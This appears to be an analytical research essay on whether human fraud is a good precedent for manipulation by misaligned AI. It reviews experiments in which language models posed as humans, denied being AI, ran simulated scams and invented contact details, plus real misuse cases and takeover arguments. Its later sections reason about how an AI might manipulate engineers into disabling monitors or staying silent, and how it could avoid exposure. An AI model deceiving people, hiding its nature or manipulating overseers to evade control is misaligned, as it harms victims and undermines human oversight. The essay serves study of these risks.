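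They provide very little on the second question. A fraudster wants the victim to be real, because he earns nothing otherwise. He starts the conversation, keeps it going and forgives odd answers, as Lenny's callers did. When the bot asks for an account number, he was already hoping to give it one. A misaligned AI would have to approach people who had no such plans and persuade them to act against their own interests.

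Some ordinary people have strong wishes too. Jean Booth wanted her soldier to exist at least as much as any scammer wants a rich victim, and she explained away far worse contradictions than a "good morning" in the evening. But a scammer who believes in a bot risks only some time and a mule account, and he never has to take the bot's advice or send it his savings.

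## Language models in the con artist's role: trust, willingness and cost

Gressel and colleagues tested whether a language model could win over someone who wants nothing from it, which the scam-baiting studies don't show. Their volunteers thought they had joined a study of how people form relationships online.

### A week of texting with a person and a machine

Each volunteer agreed to chat with two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person and the other a language model agent, but the volunteers believed both were people. Both partners followed a seven-day plan that the researchers drew from scammers' playbooks, but kept the conversation platonic.

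The human partners had six hours of training and chatted as part of their normal work at a university. The agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which newer models far surpass. It posed as a software engineer from Mumbai or a social media consultant from Delhi, and had instructions to deny being an AI.

A chatbot would normally reveal itself by replying at once in long, faultless paragraphs. The researchers' software therefore broke up the model's replies, added small typing errors and waited before sending them. It also stayed offline overnight, summarised each day's chat for the model to refer back to, and sometimes sent a friendly message if the volunteer went quiet.

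On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 people in the final analysis, about ten installed the app the model recommended (46%) and four installed the one the human recommended (18%). In questionnaires, they also reported more trust in the model, by a margin that chance alone would produce less than 1% of the time (p = 0.007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust. The model also scored higher for reliability, but that gap was small enough to be due to chance.

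The app result is less certain than the trust result because it rests on a difference of about six people. Chance would produce such a gap about 3% of the time if everyone who installed the human's app also installed the model's, and about 18% of the time if nobody installed both. The two also recommended different apps, the human a puzzle game and the model a productivity app, so some people may simply have preferred the productivity app.

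The volunteers sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the model. One described it as "a very good listener" and another found the chats "almost addictive". An employee who chats as part of the job may well be less attentive than a model that only chats. That probably helps explain the result, and a scammer who used the model would have the same advantage.

Some volunteers briefly suspected that they were talking to an AI. One asked, and was satisfied when the model said it was typing between work projects. When the model forgot a volunteer's name or introduced itself twice, volunteers accepted excuses such as "Sorry, I am so forgetful today". Once the researchers revealed that one partner was a machine, 20 of the 22 volunteers identified it correctly, which the researchers attributed to hindsight. But guessing would have produced only about 11 correct answers, so most people had noticed real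 differences without acting on them. A warning during the week might have helped them, but the study did not test this.

The experiment probably made the model look better in some ways than it would in a real fraud. The human partners lacked the months of practice that real scammers have. The volunteers had to chat every day, whereas most people ignore messages from strangers. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out, for reasons the researchers considered unrelated to the study. Installing a free app is also a small request, so the 46% doesn't indicate how many people would send their savings.

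However, the task was close to the work of novices in scam compounds, who build trust and then hand the victim over to someone senior. The study is good evidence that a 2025 model could do much of that work for a week with a willing partner. It provides no evidence about whether a model could keep this up for months, as some long cons require, or get the victim to pay.

### Ten models and a free patio set

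A model that can win trust may still refuse to help a fraudster. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026), who works for the security company F-Secure, tested whether ten current models would run a simple scam in which a seller offers an item for free, takes a delivery fee in advance and never delivers.

Each model played a seller who had listed free patio furniture, with instructions to get the buyer to send $70 for delivery, or $35 now and $35 later. The instructions did not include the word "scam" or any trick to get around safeguards. The same model also played the buyer, as one of four characters who ranged from credulous to guarded. Each model ran 120 simulated sales, and the buyer paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200 sales across all models (61%).

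| Model | Buyer paid in advance | Seller agreed to payment on delivery | Seller refused or warned the buyer | Buyer left or nothing settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 104 | 2 | 1 | 13 |
| GLM 5.3 | 102 | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 99 | 4 | 13 | 4 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 92 | 1 | 0 | 27 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 90 | 29 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 89 | 12 | 0 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 78 | 41 | 0 | 1 |
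| Muse Spark Open | 58 | 1 | 55 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 25 | 88 | 7 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0 | 0 | 120 | 0 |

Counting only refusals would hide much of the difference between these models. Claude Opus rarely refused, but it usually let the buyer pay on delivery, which protected the buyer as well as a refusal would have. Sonnet and GPT also let nearly all the guarded buyers pay on delivery, but they took money from most of the others.

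The guarded buyer would not send money to a stranger without some sign that they were a real person who could be found. When the seller went along with the scam, guarded buyers paid in 21% of sales, compared with 87% to 92% for the other three characters. Some models overcame this caution by making up a name and phone number. Kimi gave an invented number in 16 of these conversations, and the buyer paid every time.

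In 472 sales, the seller's messages or private reasoning showed that it recognised a possible scam. The buyer kept the money in 339 of these sales and lost it in the other 133. In some of the sales where the buyer lost money, the model reasoned that it was an honest seller. In one, Sonnet reasoned, "I do intend to deliver," though it had no furniture to deliver.

The 61% figure is weaker evidence of willingness to defraud than it appears. Honest sellers sometimes ask for delivery fees in advance, and the instructions did not say that the furniture did not exist, so a model that went along may have mistaken the sale for a real one. This explanation is less convincing for the invented phone numbers, and it does not apply to models that recognised the scam and took the money anyway.

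The buyers were also models, told to want the furniture and aware that they were in a simulation, so their payments do not predict how often people would pay. Since each model played both roles, a low figure could also mean the model was a wary buyer. In a few cases, the buyer dismissed a genuine safety warning as an attempt to hijack its instructions.

### A romance scam from start to finish

In *Cheap Date?*, Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026) gave language model agents the harder task of running a romance scam across a simulated dating site, social network and webmail service. A run succeeded if the agent sent an email that asked for a bank transfer and included payment details.

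EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026) describes a test of 19 models, each run ten times, in which 21 runs got as far as requesting a bank transfer. All 21 used open-source models, which anyone can download and run. The smallest models lacked the skill to finish. The most advanced closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, generally stopped earlier because of their safeguards. The simulated targets always complied, so the 11% success rate measures whether the agents could and would complete the steps, not how persuasive they were.

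The closed models did much better here than in Squire's test, where GPT and Sonnet took the money in most sales. One likely reason is that a romance scam looks like a crime, whereas a furniture sale looks like ordinary business until the seller fails to deliver. Safeguards that respond to signs of harm will work best against frauds that look harmful from the start.

Long cons often don't look harmful at first. Gressel and colleagues ran three companies' content filters on 250 invented conversations that covered the opening and trust-building stages of a pig-butchering scam. None of the filters correctly identified any of them, although one caught 98% of invented tax scams. The filters judged messages one at a time, and a message that asks how someone's day went is harmless if a friend sends it. The researchers also instructed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to pose as human, then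 asked each one 100 times, in various ways, whether it was an AI, and none admitted it. The models were from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

The evidence on whether models help people plan fraud is more encouraging. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested text-based models and rated 88.5% of their responses as offering little that a would-be fraudster could act on. Between 5% and 7% looked ready to use or showed specialist insight, and nearly all of these came from open models with weakened safeguards. But scam compounds already have training manuals, so refusing to advise them may not hinder them much, and they have more to gain from a model that chats with victims for them.

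Squire's test and the romance scam simulation measured whether a model would follow a criminal's instructions. The argument about misaligned AI depends on whether a model would choose to deceive someone for aims of its own, which neither measured, so refusals in these tests are only indirect evidence about that risk.

### What happens when conversation costs cents

Squire spent $18.12 on 1,200 simulated sales, or about 1.5 cents each, including the buyer's side. Francis and colleagues put the average cost of a simulated romance scam at about 30 cents. They estimate that capable open-source models could cut a scammer's costs by more than 90% compared with human labour.

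Savings like these affect which people a scammer should pursue. In Herley's model, the best cutoff depends on the cost of pursuing someone who never pays, relative to the gain from someone who does. The table uses the earlier example of 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are viable and bring in $900 each, and varies only the cost of a conversation.

| | $100 per conversation | $10 per conversation | 30 cents per conversation |
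|---|---|---|---|
| Viable people pursued, out of 1,000 | 340 | about 800 | about 997 |
| Others pursued, out of 99,000 | 1,287 | about 16,700 | about 82,700 |
| Profit | $177,000 | about $555,000 | about $870,000 |

Cutting the cost of each conversation from $100 to $10 more than doubles the number of victims and triples the profit. At 30 cents, the scammer makes the most money by pursuing nearly everyone, because 3,000 failed conversations cost no more than one victim brings in.

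Small frauds would benefit too. If each conversation cost $5 of a worker's time, a scammer who took $70 from each victim could chat with everybody at a profit only if more than one person in 14 paid. At Squire's 1.5 cents per conversation, about one in 4,700 would be enough.

Cheap conversation could also make scam messages more believable. If each pursuit costs only cents, a scammer saves very little by using an absurd first message to put off people unlikely to fall for the scam. He would then do better with a believable message, and people who rely on spotting crude ones would lose a useful warning sign.

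A scammer could instead spend the savings on one valuable target. The baiting system that Spokoyny and colleagues built cost about $2 a day while it talked to hundreds of scammers. Even if a single target cost that much, a year of conversation would come to $730, trivial compared with the $47.1 million that Shan Hanes sent from his bank.

These figures leave out several costs. The simulated romance scam used compliant targets and skipped the months of daily chat, so a real one would cost more. Scammers must also pay for advertising, replace accounts that platforms ban, and find ways to receive the money. Once conversation is nearly free, those expenses limit the fraud instead. If many gangs automated at once, they would also compete for the same victims, and each might earn less than the table shows.

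Between late 2024 and 2025, insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for commercial models, and that cost was the main obstacle to automation. The 90% saving reported by Francis and colleagues is for open-source models tested a year or more later, so both findings could be right. If they are, cost has become a much smaller obstacle.

### What scammers already use AI for

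Gressel and colleagues asked 34 of their insiders about AI, and all said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Workers pasted in victims' messages to get replies, and also used it to translate and to rewrite rough drafts in another voice, such as that of an upper-class professional. Face-swapping on short video calls was also routine. Fewer than 35% described experiments in which one worker used models to answer several victims at once.

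No one told the researchers about a gang that had fully automated the trust-building stage, but most staff in the division they mapped did conversational work that models could take over. The researchers expect people to keep handling the final stage, where the victim pays.

Translation may have made the largest difference so far. Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, the trafficked worker who posed as "Ella", speaks Malayalam. *Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026) reports that his targets came from at least 17 countries and included a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan, a pastry chef in Turkey and a port officer in Argentina. Without software, he probably could not have written to most of them in their own languages.

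Companies sell such software ready-made. *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026), written for the American research group C4ADS, investigates two products used in compounds in Myanmar and the Philippines. One, KT Smart Translation, translates more than 100 languages and includes a chatbot built on GPT-4 that can play a role. A user can give the chatbot knowledge of a particular industry, which might help someone with little schooling pass as an engineer.

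The other product, a set of programs from a company called 007TG, managed conversations on 15 platforms and could write automatic replies. One program helped bosses control their workers by taking random screenshots of employees' desktops and using AI to write reports on their behaviour. It also tracked changes in the mood of the targets' replies, probably to show whether workers were making progress. The company closed in December 2025 and blamed hackers.

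The product descriptions show what the software could do, but not how much more money it made for the gangs. Both companies claimed to serve ordinary businesses that wanted customers abroad, but they advertised heavily on Telegram and accepted cryptocurrency. Di Girolamo suspects that their developers had scammers in mind.

### Cases the AI companies found

AI companies can see some of the scammers' side of this because criminals use their models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency, very likely run from Cambodia, that targeted young Indonesian men. Social media advertisements led them to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. Human scammers then took over with help from ChatGPT, and a "mentor" pressed the men to pay for a series of "missions". The scammers had ChatGPT prepare daily reports that listed how much they hoped to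 take from each man at the end of the scam.

The scammers' own messages suggest that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. OpenAI thinks the paid advertisements did much to attract the targets, and that AI-written text alone was not decisive. Another romance-baiting operation had many false starts, according to OpenAI, and some targets called it a scam or told the scammers to leave them alone.

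The second case in the 2026 report was a recovery scam. The criminals used ChatGPT to pose as lawyers and to make fake bar association cards and confidentiality agreements, which were meant to discourage victims from seeking help elsewhere. Scammers who don't use AI also isolate their victims.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the largest known case of automated courtship. A Chinese app studio built more than 20 dating apps and told users that everyone on them was human. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic found over 4,700 invented people, all played by its model Claude, in conversation with at least 25,000 users. Claude produced about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most about 94 per user.

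Claude's characters outnumbered the real people on the apps by about three to one. The studio paid the real people to do what Claude could not, such as appear on live video, to convince suspicious users that the service was genuine. Users paid for the conversation itself, buying coins to refill an allowance that messages used up.

Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. The studio's instructions resembled those for an ordinary companion app, and the fraud was not visible from any single conversation. In a few cases, users mentioned a serious illness or acute distress, and the model identified the harm in its reasoning but continued anyway. Anthropic banned the accounts and told other AI companies what it had found.

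This case is strong evidence that a model can talk to tens of thousands of people at once under false identities, outside a laboratory and without a person approving each message. It is weaker evidence of how well a model can persuade, because the users had come to the apps to meet someone and each purchase was presumably small. Anthropic also published no figures for how much they spent or how many realised they were talking to machines.

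### How much has changed?

The FBI's first figures on AI-related crime are modest compared with these accounts. Investment scams made up more than $632 million of the $893 million in losses for 2025 (Chowdhury, 2026, *AI investment scams cost Americans $632 million*). These AI-related scams accounted for about 7% of all the investment fraud reported to the FBI. The average AI-related complaint involved about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints, but this may only be because many of the AI-related losses came from investment fraud, which is costly with or without AI.

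The true share of fraud that involves AI is probably much higher than reported, because a victim can't tell that a worker in Myanmar used ChatGPT to polish a message. But a scam that involves AI might have succeeded without it. Nobody has measured how much of the loss AI caused, so we can't tell whether it has made fraud worse.

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of criminal forums, drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts and messages from over 15 years. It found a lot of interest in generative AI but little disruption. AI had not made crime much easier for beginners, who still preferred ready-made scripts, and skilled criminals mostly used it for ordinary programming tasks. The study also found signs that the safeguards on mainstream models were limiting harm.

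Hughes and colleagues mainly studied technical crime such as hacking, and they chose to focus on the online underground rather than organised gangs, so their study largely leaves out the scam compounds. Even so, they found that AI was having the most effect where criminals had already automated their work, including social media bots and some romance scams. Those scams consist largely of repetitive conversation, which is also the part of a long con that language models have so far done best.

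## Where the comparison between fraud and AI manipulation breaks down

Fraudsters nearly always want money. People who worry about misaligned AI fear that it would use manipulation to get something else, such as access to a system or an engineer's silence. They disagree about how much con artists can teach us about that kind of manipulation.

### Who uses fraud as evidence

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the best-known case that an AI could gain power by manipulating people. Bostrom lists social manipulation among six "superpowers" that could help an AI take control of the world, according to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's chapter summary. The AI could use it to escape human control and win support. Bostrom also warns that people "are not secure systems", as quoted in Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*.

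Bostrom counts an AI's skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, and no con artist comes near that. Fraud supports the weaker claim that much less skill is enough to deceive some people. Bostrom also compared a supercomputer's relation to us with a man's to a mouse. The computer scientist Ernest Davis asked whether it might be more like an elephant's to a mouse, since he doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power.

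Steinhardt (2026) uses fraud more directly in *Cognitive security as an AI safety cause area*. He argues that AI will increasingly threaten people's control over their own beliefs and actions, and one of his examples is the fake video meeting at Arup. He says many of the victims so far were already vulnerable, but the Arup employee was "a typical finance professional". He expects more people to become vulnerable as AI improves, and "in the worst case, everyone". The Arup case is good evidence that a competent professional can be deceived, but it doesn't show that everyone can be. Moreover, people planned that fraud and used AI only for the faces and voices.

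*Slightly super persuasion will do* uses dictators as its precedent instead. An AI could back several ambitious people at once and put more effort into those who made progress, or it could win over the head of one AI company. The essay reports a friend's objection that people, unlike software, notice strange events and adapt to them. It replies that Lenin and Napoleon took power anyway. It concedes that most people with such ambitions fail, but doesn't try to count them. One reader added that evolution has long rewarded people for persuading others, so machines may find it harder to surpass us at persuasion than at mathematics.

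*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* makes the narrower claim that an AI might only have to convince a government official that a long-serving adviser was secretly disloyal, not that 1 + 1 = 3. "Donnie" did something similar when he turned Jean Booth against her friends.

*Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots* concludes that AI with extreme powers of persuasion over individuals is probably not a serious danger yet, and identifies dependence on AI companions as a greater concern. Its review of decades of research found that most techniques of influence have small effects that soon fade. However, much of that research tested brief contacts, without the false evidence that a long con provides.

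AI companies have also disagreed about how to treat the risk. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. The framework covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. The ruin of one small bank would probably fall below that threshold, and the framework deals with a model's hidden aims separately. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk in April 2025, leaving it to other rules such as its usage policies.

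Some warnings about AI takeover do not depend on manipulation. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky says that by "defeat" he means AI could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, not that it would subtly manipulate them. Showing that the comparison with fraud fails completely would not refute his argument.

### One particular person

Fraudsters can take money from whoever responds. If one person in 1,000 pays, a gang that contacts 100,000 people will find about 100 victims. An AI that needed the approval of one particular engineer would have only a one in 1,000 chance at the same rate. Contacting other people would not improve that chance, which weakens the fourth premise of the argument from precedent, that cheap conversation lets a machine reach far more people, or specific people it chooses.

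But an AI would rarely need to persuade one particular person. Criminals who call help desks need only someone in the right job, and if 50 engineers could grant the approval, the chance of persuading at least one would rise to about 5%. The average rate also comes largely from fraudsters who gave up quickly on most people, whereas an AI could spend a year studying one person.

There are few good precedents for this kind of patience with a chosen target. The fraudsters who imitated Ferrari's chief executive had evidently prepared for their target, but the target exposed them by asking one question. Nobody knows whether the person who deceived Shan Hanes chose him because he ran a bank or learned that later.

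*Slightly super persuasion will do* suggests that the heads of AI companies would be easier to manipulate than most people, because they already expect AI to turn out well and are fond of what they have made. That is plausible, but the essay does not test it. These executives also have advisers and long experience of being courted by people who want something.

A failed attempt would also have worse consequences for an AI than for a scammer. A scammer loses almost nothing when a stranger blocks him, but an AI that alarmed an engineer at the company that runs it might prompt an investigation.

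### An act that colleagues can see

Most people are used to sending money and can do it alone. Disabling a safeguard, such as the software that monitors what an AI system does, is unusual and often leaves a record that colleagues can read. This difference counts against the fifth premise, that tactics which persuade people to send money also persuade them to grant access, run errands or keep quiet.

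Fraudsters have good reason to isolate their victims, because one objector can make a large difference. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, people gave an obviously wrong answer about a third of the time when everyone else in the room gave it. *Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots* reports that the rate fell to between 5% and 10% when one other person disagreed. In a version of Milgram's experiment in which two accomplices refused to go on, only 10% of participants continued to the highest shock, compared with 65% in the original. The review also reports that flattery works best in private, because witnesses tend to resent it.

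Colleagues do not always object, though, and an objection may not stop the fraud. Senior employees at Heartland Tri-State approved wire transfers that exceeded the bank's own limit. When a cook in Kentucky refused to take part in the strip-search hoax, the manager carried on. An unusual act can also look routine if someone divides it into small steps or describes it as a repair.

Colleagues might also ask the same AI for a second opinion. If an office relied on copies of one model for its checks, agreement among the copies could be as weak as evidence as agreement among the accomplices in the big store.

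Of the three things in the fifth premise, silence is the least affected by witnesses. Colleagues who might notice someone switching off a monitor will rarely notice someone's decision not to report a suspicion.

### One exposed AI and its copies

A con has to last only until the victim pays, and an exposed fraudster can start again under another name. But copies of an AI model have the same training, so if one clearly deceives someone, the developer has reason to suspect the rest and can withdraw them all. Suspicion spread in a similar way after Madoff's arrest, when clients pulled their money from advisers who had nothing to do with him.

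Holding many deceptive conversations would therefore endanger the AI as well as help it, which again weakens the fourth premise. Suppose that each conversation had a one in 10,000 chance of giving someone undeniable proof. An AI that held 10,000 such conversations would have a 63% chance of exposure, and one that held 100,000 would almost certainly be exposed. A scam gang can survive thousands of exposures because it loses only one account each time.

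Investigators can also test an AI in ways they can't test a con artist. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) points out that a chatbot's covert persuasion has to appear in what it writes. Outside auditors could repeatedly send it the same questions and look for changes in the answers.

An audit might still miss an AI that deceived one person and behaved normally with everybody else. Like most fraud victims, that person might tell nobody. If they did report the lie, they might be told that chatbots often make mistakes.

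Exposure may also do less damage than this argument assumes. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. People noticed quickly, but newer versions of Grok remain in use. The episode was not evidence that Grok had hidden aims, so it is only a rough guide to how people would react to an AI that had them.

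### Obeying an operator

The third premise is that machines can carry out the con artist's routine. In the experiments that support it, people told the models what to do. The models' success is evidence that they can carry out the routine and will follow instructions, but not that they intend to deceive anyone.

*Agentic Relationship Harm* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026) tested this kind of obedience with 110 requests. In half, the user wanted help manipulating someone, for example by making an urgent request for money feel reasonable. In the other half, the user feared being manipulated. A good assistant should refuse the first user and help the second, even though both may ask about secrecy or moving to a private app.

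The researchers added a filter that checked Llama 3.2's replies for manipulation in relationships. Compared with a general safety instruction, the filter raised the refusal rate for manipulative requests by about 34 percentage points and the share of protective answers by 39 points. Llama 3.2 is far weaker than current models, and another model graded the answers. Every request came from a user, so the results do not show whether a model would manipulate someone without being asked.

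Defenders of the argument from precedent can accept all this. They use fraud to estimate what an AI with hidden aims could do, and other evidence to judge how likely such an AI is. If one existed, its ability to run a con under instruction would be a reasonable guide to its ability to run one for its own aims.

Cases where people used an AI to deceive others would be an imperfect guide to an AI acting alone, because the operators did more than supply an aim. They wrote the plan, set up the accounts and in some studies checked the messages. Without them, the AI would have to do this work itself and hide it from the company that runs it, which may keep records of its conversations. A worker in a scam compound doesn't have to hide the fraud from the bosses, who are part of it.

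### Frauds that nobody hears about

Well-documented frauds are mostly ones that succeeded. Suppose callers try to trick 1,000 help desks and succeed at ten. If eight of the successes and two of the 990 failures reach the news, the method will seem to readers to work 80% of the time, when the true figure is 1%. This is a problem for the first premise, that conversation alone can bring ordinary people to costly acts, because cases like Heartland show that it can happen but not how often.

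Some evidence avoids part of this bias. The Office of Fair Trading counted everyone who ignored its imitation prize letters, and the databases that postal inspectors seized include victims who never complained. But those studies involved a free questionnaire and payments of around $20 or $30, and no comparable count exists for long cons.

The bias can also hide successful frauds. Somebody may notice money missing from an account, but a person who was deceived into passing on information or keeping quiet may never find out. The frauds most relevant to the fifth premise are therefore probably the least likely to be recorded, so their scarcity in the records is only weak evidence that they are rare.

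### An assistant is not a stranger

The comparison with fraud may understate the risk from AI in one important respect. A fraudster starts as a stranger and has to find a victim, invent an identity and earn trust. A pig-butchering worker, for example, spends the first few conversations trying to learn about the victim's work, health and family. Millions of people already consult an AI assistant every day and tell it these things.

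Velez and colleagues recruited 3,160 registered voters to use a chatbot they had built. They asked participants who already used AI to have their usual assistant write a document that passed their preferences on to the new one. After four weeks of ordinary use, average trust in the new chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale, more than participants' trust in AI in general. The rise was small, but trust started above the middle of the scale.

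In the discussion of *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive*, one contributor expects AI to become both executive assistant and trusted adviser to people in power. It would summarise documents for them and so control much of what they see. The big-store gang had to forge telegrams and share prices, whereas an assistant in that position could mislead someone with genuine documents by leaving some out.

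These advantages strengthen the third premise, because the assistant could skip the hardest part of the routine. They also strengthen the fifth, because the assistant may already have the access that a hacker has to trick someone into giving. Its closest precedents are trusted insiders, such as Madoff and the bribed support agents at Coinbase, rather than strangers on dating sites.

However, trust in an assistant for one task may not carry over to others. Someone who relies on it to plan a holiday may still refuse to let it choose their investments. In the same experiment, covert persuasion seemed to work somewhat better on people who had trusted the chatbot beforehand (an effect of 0.060 standard deviations, against 0.021 for the others), but the difference could be due to chance.

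### Does more time mean more influence?

Long cons suggest that a deceiver with more time gains more influence. *Risks from AI persuasion* makes a similar assumption when it suggests limiting the time people spend with AI. The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues is the best test so far of whether time alone gives a persuasive chatbot more influence.

After the first four weeks, the researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups and paid them to have at least ten conversations a week. One group used a chatbot instructed to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of those two groups also had a single conversation with a different chatbot that openly argued against their view.

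| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Words in sentences that named the policy | 54 per conversation (median) | 212 |

(A standard deviation measures how much opinions vary from person to person.) The shift of one percentage point was too small to distinguish from zero, although the more sensitive measure in the first row showed a slight effect.

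The covert chatbot had few chances to argue about basic income in eight weeks. It mentioned the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw it come up. That 40% would have been higher if the researchers had not added economic news and suggested topics partway through. On average, users had two or three conversations that mentioned basic income. At 54 words each, that is roughly 100 to 160 words in total, fewer than in the one open conversation.

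The result was weak partly because covert arguments were rare, but also because they had little effect on the people who received them. Among people who received a covert argument because of the experiment, the researchers estimated an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings received its arguments more than twice as often as those with few openings, but were no more persuaded. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect grew over time.

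Users rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Yet they trusted it about as much as the control group trusted theirs, and used it about as much during the experiment. This is some evidence that mild suspicion does not quickly stop people from trusting or using an assistant.

These results count against the idea that an AI could change people's minds through long exposure alone. They are a weaker test of the long con because the chatbot had to wait for a suitable topic, whereas a fraudster can steer every conversation towards his aim. The chatbot also had to stay restrained, relied on instructions rather than special training, and talked to people who knew they were in a study.

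An earlier part of the experiment suggests how much control of the topic matters. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented social media favourably to some and even-handedly to others. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the covert arguments about basic income. Three weeks later, a shift of 0.101 standard deviations remained.

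Repetition may also have limits. *Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots* cites research in which people's liking for something peaked after they had seen it 10 to 20 times and then declined. But the review also argues that emotional attachment takes time, and describes a man whose conversation with a chatbot grew more intense over 21 days. A fraudster spends weeks building that attachment and may not argue for anything until the end.

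Nobody has yet tested that sequence properly. The participants in the open conversation talked to an unfamiliar chatbot in a survey, not the assistant they had used for three months. In the study by Gressel and colleagues, the request came from a partner the volunteers had chatted with for a week, but every volunteer had the full week, so the study can't show how much difference the week made. An experiment would have to compare responses to the same request from a new assistant and a familiar one.
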